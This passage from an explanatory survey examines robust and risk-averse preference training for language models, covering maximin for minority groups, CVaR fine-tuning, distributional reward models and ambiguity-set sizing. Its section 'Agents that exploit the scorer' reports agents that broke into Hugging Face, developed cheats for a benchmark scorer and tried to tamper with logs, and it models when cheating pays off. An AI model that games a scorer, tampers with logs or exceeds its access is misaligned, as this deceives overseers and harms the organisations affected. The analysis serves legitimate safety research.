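Their setting with 60 per cent noise comes closest to labels that are wrong overall, because it reverses every preference. If 90 per cent of people truly prefer the first response, the figure in the training data is 42 per cent. All the training probabilities lie between 40 and 60 per cent. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, DPO-PRO's best margin is zero throughout that range, so the reference policy minimises its loss. DPO-PRO beat DPO there because it learned less from the reversed preferences, but it also learned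 less from correct labels and did worse than DPO on them.

A larger ambiguity set would not recover the true preferences either. Once the set for a pair includes an even split, any nonzero margin has a worst-case loss above $\log 2$, while a margin of zero has a loss of exactly $\log 2$ whatever the labels are. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss on that pair therefore keeps the reference policy's relative preference between the two responses, including any existing preference for the confident one.

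## Does it protect people whose preferences are in the minority?

People can disagree without any label being wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of users want answer A to a question and 10 per cent want answer B. Each user gets a value of 1 from the answer they want and 0 from the other.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
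| A 50%, B 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Always giving answer A produces the highest average value but leaves the minority with nothing. Maximin gives each answer equally often, which raises the lowest value to 0.5.

Standard preference training favours the majority's answer, A. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels learns that A wins 90 per cent of comparisons, so it scores A about 2.2 points above B. The minority's preferences show up only as apparent uncertainty about what the majority wants. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives A 90 per cent of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives B about once in 3.5 billion answers.

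### Training on the worst-off group

Group DRO lets the adversary choose whose data count. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The worst choice of weights puts everything on the group with the highest loss. An algorithm that jumped between groups like this would be unstable, so in practice each weight changes gradually. After each step the algorithm multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{sL_g}$, where $s$ is a step size, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss. With two groups, equal starting weights, $s=0.1$ and losses that stay at 2 and 0.5, the worse-off group has 82 per cent of the weight after ten steps.

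Alignment researchers took this algorithm from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which built on earlier proposals, including one by Hu and colleagues. Its groups were types of example that a model tends to get wrong, not people with different preferences. In Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 pictures show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words usually signal a contradiction. The smallest group contains sentences that follow but include a negation.

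The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, on whichever group did worst.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

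On datasets other than Waterbirds, group DRO had almost no benefit until Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting their training data perfectly. A network with almost no loss on any training example has almost no loss on any group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to give more weight to. The failures appear only on new examples. Regularization or early stopping forces the network to make some errors in training, and group DRO then affects how those errors are distributed across groups. Early stopping lowered average accuracy by at most about three points.

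A fixed correction for group size was less reliable than group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled all groups equally often, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA came within six points of group DRO's. On MultiNLI it was 64.8 per cent, lower than with ordinary training, because the network overemphasised the rare group.

Later theory explains why reweighting fades. Take a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each update adds some multiple of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are independent, only one such sum fits every example, and training ends there whatever the weights, as long as every example keeps some weight. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) develops the argument for weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation,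 is ordinary training on the average loss.)

This limit is weaker when people really disagree. If two groups label the same pair of answers in opposite ways and the model cannot tell who is asking, no network can fit both sets of labels, so the weights still affect the result.

### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to groups of people. It proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward model must fall short of the best policy for a given group. The lower bound on this shortfall rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it is not an argument for maximin in particular. In the example with A and B, no single policy can be best for both groups, and the equal mix falls short for both.

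Their method has two stages. It starts with several reward models and assigns each labeller to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the labellers assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Nobody has to state which group they belong to, but the developers must choose the number of groups. With a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, the second stage solves

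$$\max_\pi\ \Big\{\min_u\ \mathbb E_\pi[r_u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big\}.$$

At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update on that group's reward.

A small test used GPT-2 and film reviews from IMDb. Eighty per cent of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote short, positive ones. This was possible because the two preferences are compatible. It is like adding a third answer to the opening example, worth 0.7 to everybody, which maximin would choose but averaging would not. The test supports using maximin when one answer can suit both groups, but it provides little evidence about groups whose preferences conflict.

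Chakraborty and colleagues also trained the language model Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers. For one pair, they varied the ratio of majority to minority labellers used to train a single reward model. As the ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

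The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B.

| Win rate (%) | Pair 1: majority | Pair 1: minority | Pair 2: majority | Pair 2: minority | Pair 3: majority | Pair 3: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 10:1 data | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| One reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
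| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 baseline, but a single reward model trained on evenly split data achieved about half to four-fifths of that gain. The even split is also the fairer comparison, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe training their separate reward models on evenly divided users. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over the even split is 2 to 8 points for the minority. The evaluation used 50 prompts, and if each counts once, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The majority lost nothing in any pair, so this test, like the film reviews, showed no trade-off.

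### Naming the group in the prompt

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced group-robust preference optimization, which uses no reward model. The method computes the DPO loss separately for each group's comparisons and minimises the highest loss. It updates the group weights by the multiplicative rule above, and divides each loss by the group's share of the data so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

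The method also adds the user's group to the prompt, so the policy can give A to one group and B to the other. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ordinary solution, applied separately to each group's prompts, then maximises reward minus KL penalty for the worst-off group too. So robust training changes nothing when the rewards are known and the policy can fit every group. Any benefit must come from limited data or a limited model, which force some groups to share errors.

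Without the group's name, the method would behave quite differently from maximin over rewards. If two groups have opposite preferences and everyone within each group agrees, the worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of zero. The same is true whenever an ambiguity set includes an even split of the labels. So if the reference policy gives A 80 per cent of the time, the trained policy would too.

In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the robust versions had lower worst-group errors than both ordinary training and a fixed correction for group size. Their advantage was largest when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

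They then trained Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with answers from many countries, using between 309 and 712 questions from each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. This test replaced the DPO loss with IPO, a squared loss with a fixed target margin. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than plain IPO, and the gap between countries narrowed. The robust version raised the weights of the two countries on which the model had done badly before preference training. If the countries are numbered in the order listed, these were Egypt and Japan, two of the three with the most data, so the weights depended more on difficulty than on the amount of data.

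These were real opinions, but for each country the training data recorded the most popular answer as the winner and a random alternative as the loser. A question that split a country 51 to 49 therefore looked unanimous, so the method could not protect the 49 per cent.

Both methods date from 2024, and researchers have since questioned whether group weights are enough. *TPO* reports results for a version with group weights alone, which it treats as equivalent to the method of Ramesh and colleagues. When the mix of groups changed at test time, this version raised worst-group accuracy from 76.2 to 76.8 per cent on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and left it at 83.4 per cent on a Llama model with 1 billion. On the Qwen model, a version with only robustness to altered prompts reached 80.4 per cent, and the full method reached 81.7. This is weak evidence about minorities because the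 six groups were clusters of similar texts, not of people, but it suggests that group weights can do very little.

Other successors change what the model learns about each person. *A-IPO* (2025) infers preferences from the intent behind a prompt, and criticises an earlier group-based method for depending on an accurate division into groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies the normalisation in GRPO, where a "group" is a batch of responses. It argues that this normalisation has a structural flaw when rewards are distributed differently for different people. Xu and colleagues do not use named groups, though Sahu and Wells complain that existing robust DPO methods ignore differences between people.

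### The dispute over maximin

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their objective with an egalitarian rule from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, that society should maximise the lowest utility of any individual. The case is strongest when the same people keep losing. If a chatbot follows the average preference on every question, a minority with consistently different wishes may lose every time, and the majority's gains do not compensate them.

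Critics can object that maximin ignores how many people are in each group. If the minority shrinks from 10 per cent to one person in a thousand, the policy still splits its answers equally, so each of 999 people loses half a point for one person to gain half a point. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to could reasonably prefer the policy that always gives A.

One reply is to apply the minimum to each group's total over all questions. A group that loses on this question but wins on most others is then not the worst off, so maximin does not favour it. Another is to compromise by minimising $1-\chi$ times the average loss plus $\chi$ times the worst group's loss, as Ramesh and colleagues propose. But when the same mixture is applied to the values in the opening example, with groups weighted by size, the best policy jumps from always giving A to splitting its answers equally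 once $\chi$ passes about 0.44. *TPO* instead limits how far the group weights can move from the groups' shares in the training data. In this example, that also produces a jump, at the point where the minority's weight can reach one half.

The result also depends on how developers divide users into groups. Suppose they divide the same users by region, and every region has the same 90:10 split. Always giving A then scores 0.9 in each region, so maximin selects it and the minority gets nothing. Sen's rule concerns individuals, and a group's average can hide the individuals who do worst. Dividing people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids this failure unless there are too few groups. In supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO kept high worst-group accuracy even when the groups were imperfectly specified. This offers some reassurance, but those groups were also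 types of example, for which a correct answer exists.

Scale may be the hardest problem, because maximin has to compare one group's reward with another's. If the minority's reward for B is 10 instead of 1, maximin gives B only 9 per cent of the time, because that is enough to make the minority's expected reward equal to the majority's. If developers instead keep the reward at 1 and subtract one point from both of the minority's scores, maximin always gives B. Reward ensembles have the same zero-point problem, since the subtraction leaves preference comparisons unchanged.

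The loss used by Ramesh and colleagues avoids the zero-point problem but is biased toward groups whose members disagree. If a group's members split 60 to 40 on every comparison, its average loss cannot fall below 0.67, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Training may therefore keep giving the divided group more weight even when no policy could serve it better.

A group with extreme scores can dominate in the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of users dislike every answer, scoring A at −5 and B at −4.9, while everyone else scores A at 1 and B at 0. The unhappy group is the worst off under every policy, so maximin always gives B. Compared with A, this raises that group's score by 0.1 points and lowers everyone else's by 1 point.

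Developers could measure each group's gain over the reference policy instead. If that policy gives both answers equally often, any change makes one group worse off, so the policy stays the same. Minimising the worst regret would give A about 91 per cent of the time. None of these rules depends on why a group is unhappy. Its members may have a serious need that the model doesn't meet, or they may want the model to insult their neighbours, and developers have to judge which before they include the group's reward in the minimum.

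## Does penalising the worst outcomes reduce harmful behaviour?

A policy can serve every group of users well on average and still give an occasional harmful answer. Developers can try to prevent this by training the policy to raise its lowest reward scores instead of its average score. This approach relies on the reward model giving harmful answers low scores, whereas the methods for uncertain rewards allow for errors in the reward model.

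### Training on the worst answers

Suppose a policy produces ten answers with the scores from the earlier example, eight of 2 and two of −1. To raise CVaR over the worst 40 per cent, the standard algorithm weights each of the four lowest-scoring answers by its score minus the highest of those four scores. The weights are −3, −3, 0 and 0, so the update makes the two bad answers less likely.

No answer gets a positive weight, so a policy that rarely answers well has little to learn from. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, therefore narrow training to the worst answers gradually. They start from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and train on every answer in each batch of 128 for the first 30 iterations. After that they discard a growing share of the highest-scoring answers and run ordinary PPO on the rest. They end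 with the worst 52 of the 128 answers on film reviews and the worst 26 on Wikipedia comments. They reach those levels only in the last 5 per cent of training, so most of the training is less risk-averse than the stated risk level suggests.

In each task, the model continued a text from its opening words. It had to make film reviews positive and keep Wikipedia comments and web text free of toxicity. The table shows GPT-2's average classifier scores (higher is better) on the worst test prompts. Quark is an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour.

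| Training | Film reviews: sentiment | Wikipedia comments: non-toxicity | Web text: non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The gains over RLHF on the two toxicity tasks are several times the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because its scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between runs. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the film-review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

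Risk-averse training also raised the average score over all prompts, which is odd for a method that gives up average performance to improve results in the tail. When Chaudhary and colleagues narrowed the tail from 40 to 20 per cent, the average film-review score rose from 1.57 to 1.76. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability, also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. The policy may have moved further from the reference policy, in which case RLHF with a weaker KL penalty might have achieved some of the same gain.

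The same classifiers supplied the training reward and scored the test answers. In one example, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model's continuation describes the acting as fantastic. The classifier scored this continuation well above the RLHF model's, although it hardly makes sense as part of the review.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare harms. Each batch mixes answers to many prompts, so the lowest scores tend to come from the most hostile prompts. The table likewise shows average answers to bad prompts, not the worst answers to ordinary ones. Training on the worst 20 per cent of answers gives each one at most five times its usual influence. The film-review run sampled about 25,000 answers. In a run of that length, a model that recommended a fatal dose once in 10,000 answers would do so two or three times, and a one-in-a-million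 harm would probably never appear. Developers could train on only the worst answer in 10,000, but they would then have to sample 10,000 answers for each one they used.

### When labellers apply different standards

An answer's score can also have a bad tail across labellers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Its hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Standard training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although this hurts poorer students far more than mentioning it would bother the others.

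Standard preference training provably ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking therefore depends on how often people prefer an answer, and not directly on how strongly they prefer it.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and training minimises

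$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2}}\right),$$

where $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and loser of a comparison, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inconsistent labels lead to larger standard deviations. A second version predicts the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores. Developers can then rank answers by a low quantile, such as the score that an answer has only a 1 per cent chance of falling below.

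The 1 per cent quantile of a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but informative answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean but the lower 1 per cent quantile, at −2.49 compared with −1.16 for the refusal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The original prompts revealed which standard applied, because most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness half. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models with 7 billion parameters and used them to score 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to elicit harm.

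| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

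With ten scores, the low quantile roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with standard training, and helpfulness accuracy fell by two points. Each percentage in the first column is based on 187 pairs and has a standard error of up to four points, so the normal version's improvement from 25.1 to 20.3 per cent could be due to chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained no policy, so their test does not show how a chatbot would behave. The relabelling also created much of the conflict that the method then resolved. Developers who know which standard each labeller used can train separate models for helpfulness and harm, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge would be a natural approach. Their method is more useful when nobody recorded the standard.

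We also cannot tell from comparisons how bad the tail is. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0, while half of them value a second answer at 3 and the other half at −1. The labels would split evenly. They would also split evenly if the second answer's values were 1 and −3, even though its lowest value would then be −3 instead of −1. The estimated tail therefore depends partly on the shape that the developers assume for the distribution.

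Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, avoids this problem by learning from numerical ratings. His reward model, built on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, predicts 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 per cent, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. It combines the attributes with weights that depend on the prompt. To train the policy, he replaces the expected reward with the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted distribution, where a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to low rewards. This ranks individual answers in the same order as the KL-robust effective reward with $\eta=1/\lambda$.

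The way the model combines attributes can hide the disagreement that the utility function is meant to penalise. Dorka describes the result as a mixture of distributions, but his formula averages the quantiles. Suppose an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, with equal weights. A mixture would put half the probability on 0 and half on 1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every quantile level, so the result has no spread and receives no penalty for risk.

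Dorka trained one policy on the expected reward and another on a risk-averse utility. The risk-averse policy scored higher at the 5 to 25 per cent quantiles, with a similar expected reward. But these scores come from the same reward model used to train the policies, so they show that training raised the lower tail of predicted rewards, not that people would find fewer answers harmful.

### Limits on the tail of harm

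Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones in that average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), requires

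$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_0(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q_0(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ are the costs at quantile $q$ under the reference policy and the new one. The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights cover all of it, and CVaR weights cover only the costliest answers.

The condition counts reductions in cost but ignores increases. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, a policy could lower the cost by 12 at 95 per cent of the quantiles and raise it by 1,000 at the worst 5 per cent. This policy would score 11.4 and pass, although its average cost would rise by 38.6. An ordinary limit on average cost would reject it. CVaR weights have the same weakness within the tail. Chittepu and colleagues include any increases in their guarantee and expect them to shrink towards zero as training converges, but the condition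 does not ensure this.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on BeaverTails, a set of comparisons labelled separately for helpfulness and harm. They then used the cost model to judge how many answers were safe. In a separate test, they used GPT-4o mini to compare the models' answers to harmful prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training.

| Training | Safe answers, by the cost model | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
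|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a separate limit on harm. Focusing on the worst outcomes adds a few points, as scored by the cost model itself. On HarmBench, the advantage of CVaR weights is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. Power weights, which rise smoothly towards the answers with the highest cost scores, have the clearest advantage.

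The CVaR version shows the expected trade-off. Its costs were lower than Safe RLHF's in the tail but higher on average, and it did worse on helpfulness.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one policy across a range of CVaR levels so that users can choose how cautious it is when they use it. Developers would still have to limit that choice wherever a careless answer could harm someone other than the user.

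### Agents that exploit the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

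The investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening. But the behaviour fits a wider pattern. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

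Chaudhary, Siththaranjan, Dorka, Chittepu and their colleagues do not report testing their methods on agents that exploit a scorer. They all scored single answers or short continuations, whereas the Hugging Face incident involved days of coordinated action. Liu, Sun and Zheng came closer by testing max-min training in a tomato-watering environment, where an agent can earn a bonus without doing the task. But that environment is a small simulation with a shortcut that the experimenters built in.

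A successful cheat gets a high score, so it is not in the tail of low scores. Suppose an agent solves 60 per cent of its tasks honestly, and the scorer gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure. A cheat that always works would raise the average score from 0.6 to 1, and the average over the worst 20 per cent (CVaR) from 0 to 1. Training on the tail would therefore give the agent a stronger incentive to cheat than training on the overall average.

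The result changes if the scorer catches some cheats and penalises them heavily. Suppose it catches one cheat in 20 and scores it $-c$. Cheating then averages $0.95-0.05c$, which beats honest work when $c$ is below 7. Its CVaR is $(0.15-0.05c)/0.2$, which beats honest work only when $c$ is below 3. For penalties between 3 and 7, only training on CVaR favours honest work. If the agent can erase the evidence from the logs, however, the low scores disappear and both kinds of training favour cheating again.

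## How large should the set of worst cases be, and what if the truth lies outside it?

Every robust method has a setting for how wrong the proxy might be. If the ambiguity set is too small, it leaves out the true reward, and the worst case over the set is no guide to how the policy will perform. If the set is too large, it includes rewards under which almost any behaviour looks bad, and training discards even the accurate information in the proxy.

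A method that Wang and colleagues propose shows both ends of this range. It minimises worst-case regret, which is the policy's largest shortfall, over all rewards in the ambiguity set, from the best policy for the same reward. The set contains every reward function whose differences from the proxy, across all responses to a prompt, total at most $\varepsilon$. With two responses whose proxy rewards are 1 and 0, the policy always gives the first response when $\varepsilon$ is 1 or less. It gives that response 75 per cent of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 2 and 55 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is 10. When $\varepsilon$ is 100, it gives the two responses almost equally often.

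As the budget grows without limit, the policy approaches one that gives every possible response an equal chance. This would not be cautious for a language model, because nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish. Methods that penalise distance from the reference policy approach that policy instead, so with a very large budget they produce a model about as safe as the one they started from.

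### What the guarantees promise

The usual theorem guarantees that if the true reward lies in the set, the policy earns at least its worst-case value over that set. It does not give the probability that the true reward lies in the set, and the guaranteed value may be too low to be useful.

A small mistake about the size of the set need not be disastrous. If the set is a ball of rewards and the true reward lies a distance $d$ outside it, the guarantee falls by at most $d\,\|\pi\|_{p^*}$, the penalty for widening the ball by $d$. But with correlated proxies, a mistake can change the sign of the guarantee. In the earlier table, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.1 had a guaranteed gain of 0.11 at a correlation of 0.4. If the real correlation is lower, the guarantee shrinks, reaching zero at about 0.3 and −0.11 at 0.2.

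Guarantees also depend on coverage, meaning how often the responses that matter appear in the data. Wang and colleagues make this precise by weighting the error on each response $y$ by its frequency $\mu(y)$ in the data. If the weighted average error is at most $\varepsilon$, training on the worst-case value falls short of the best available policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\varepsilon\,\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

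Suppose the average error is 0.1 and the best policy always gives the same answer. If that answer makes up half of the data, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points. If it makes up 1 per cent, the limit on the shortfall is 20 points, which may exceed the whole range of the reward.

For regret training, the ratio becomes $|\pi'(y)-\pi^*(y)|/\mu(y)$, where $\pi'$ is any policy that would be best under some reward in the set. Wang and colleagues argue that this can give a tighter guarantee, because the difference cancels whatever the two policies share. The guarantee can also be much looser. An average error of 0.1 allows a one-in-a-million response to be underrated by 100,000 points, so a policy that always gives that response would be best under some reward in the set, and the ratio is a million. Wang and colleagues consider only policies within a fixed distance of the initial one, which reduces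 but does not remove this problem.

### A pilot sample and a widening budget

To set the budget, Wang and colleagues propose generating responses to a small set of prompts with the initial policy and scoring them with both the proxy and a gold model. The gap between the scores provides a base budget $\varepsilon_0$, which then widens as the policy moves away from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\varepsilon_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

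The reason for the second term is an inequality that holds for any positive number $s$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|\hat r-r^*|\big]\ \le\ s\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+s\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{|\hat r-r^*|/s}\big].$$

This is the inequality behind the KL penalty's adversary, with the size of the proxy's error in place of $\Delta$. The last term depends only on the reference policy, so the KL divergence is the only part of the bound that changes during training.

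Suppose the proxy overrates 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses by 5 points and scores the rest correctly, so the average error is 0.05. With $s=1$, the last term is 0.91. At a KL divergence of 2.1, the upper bound on the average error is 3.0, and a policy that gives the overrated responses 60 per cent of the time reaches this bound.

The inequality motivates the rule but does not imply it. The inequality limits the average error on the responses the policy gives, which can rise as the policy changes, while the budget limits the total error over all possible responses, which does not depend on the policy. The inequality's last term is also unknown without the true reward, and it is infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed.

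Wang and colleagues also trained policies with a widening budget, but they left out the base budget and set the budget to ten times the KL divergence. At the best checkpoint the divergence was about 32, so the budget was probably around 320 for each group of 16 responses. That allows an error of 20 points per response, although the proxy reward had risen by only 2.5 points since the start of training. The budget is therefore a tuning setting rather than an estimate of the proxy's error. Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on held-out prompts scored by the gold model and chose the largest of the five values they tried.

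Without a gold model, developers would need people to rate the pilot and validation responses on the same scale as the proxy. The pilot responses also come from the initial policy, where the proxy is likely to be most accurate.

### Choosing the assumed correlation

Liu and colleagues avoid using the true reward. For max-min training, they tried a range of assumed correlations and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The selected correlations were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic policy, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomato watering and RLHF.

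They published results for nine correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of these environments. The table gives true returns on their original scales (in thousands for glucose).

| Environment | Reference policy | Chosen correlation | Best of the nine | Values worse than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 (at 0.3) | −733 (at 0.4) | 7 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −11.0 (at 0.7) | −11.0 (at 0.7) | 6 |
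| Glucose | −79.7 | −48.2 (at 0.9) | −33.3 (at 0.8) | 6 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 8.24 (at 0.4) | 8.24 (at 0.4) | 4 |

All four chosen policies beat the reference policy. But in 23 of the 36 combinations, the trained policy did worse than the reference policy on the true reward, so a poor choice of correlation led to the reward hacking the method is meant to prevent.

The selection rule is also biased towards trusting the proxy. Liu and colleagues scored each policy at the correlation used to train it, and a higher correlation means a smaller ambiguity set. For any policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case therefore improves as the assumed correlation rises, even if the policy stays the same. The tomato result does not follow from the rule as stated, because the policy trained at 0.4 ranks only seventh of nine on worst-case return, although it had the highest true return and spent the least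 time in situations the reference policy had not covered.

If developers have no idea what the correlation is, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4. In the pandemic and glucose environments, policies trained with either value did worse than the reference policy. Their explanation for the pattern is that low correlations make training too conservative and high ones make it rely too much on the proxy. But too much caution cannot explain returns below the reference policy's, because a fully cautious policy would copy it. Poor estimates or incomplete training are more likely causes.

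They also suggest measuring the correlation by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval. If 100 responses give a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, and developers can use the lower end. With 1,000 responses, it runs from 0.45 to 0.55. This may be the most practical rule for real training, since people could supply the ratings. Random noise in the ratings would lower the measured correlation and make training more cautious. But if the raters favour confident answers, as the proxy does, the measured correlation will be too high.

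Their last proposal is to minimise the worst regret over all possible correlations, which would avoid choosing one. They leave this to future work.

### Tuning with the true reward

ORPO normally uses the penalty strength that gives the best true return, but Liu and colleagues also tested it without that tuning. In theory, the penalty coefficient should be the standard deviation of the proxy reward times $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, a factor that falls by only 13 per cent as $c$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

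Liu and colleagues used this formula to convert their nine correlations into ORPO coefficients. In tomato watering, none of these coefficients gave a true return above 0.84, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy and 9.10 for ORPO with its tuned setting. ORPO's success in that environment therefore depended on information that developers would not have.

Hahami and colleagues tie the adversary's penalty to the KL coefficient $\beta$. This requires no gold model, but developers still need calibrated uncertainty estimates and a value for $\beta$.

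### Sets that shrink as data accumulate

Statisticians usually shrink the radius as the sample grows, as in the Wasserstein version of robust DPO. Developers can calculate such a radius without a gold model, but it does not cover errors that every labeller makes.

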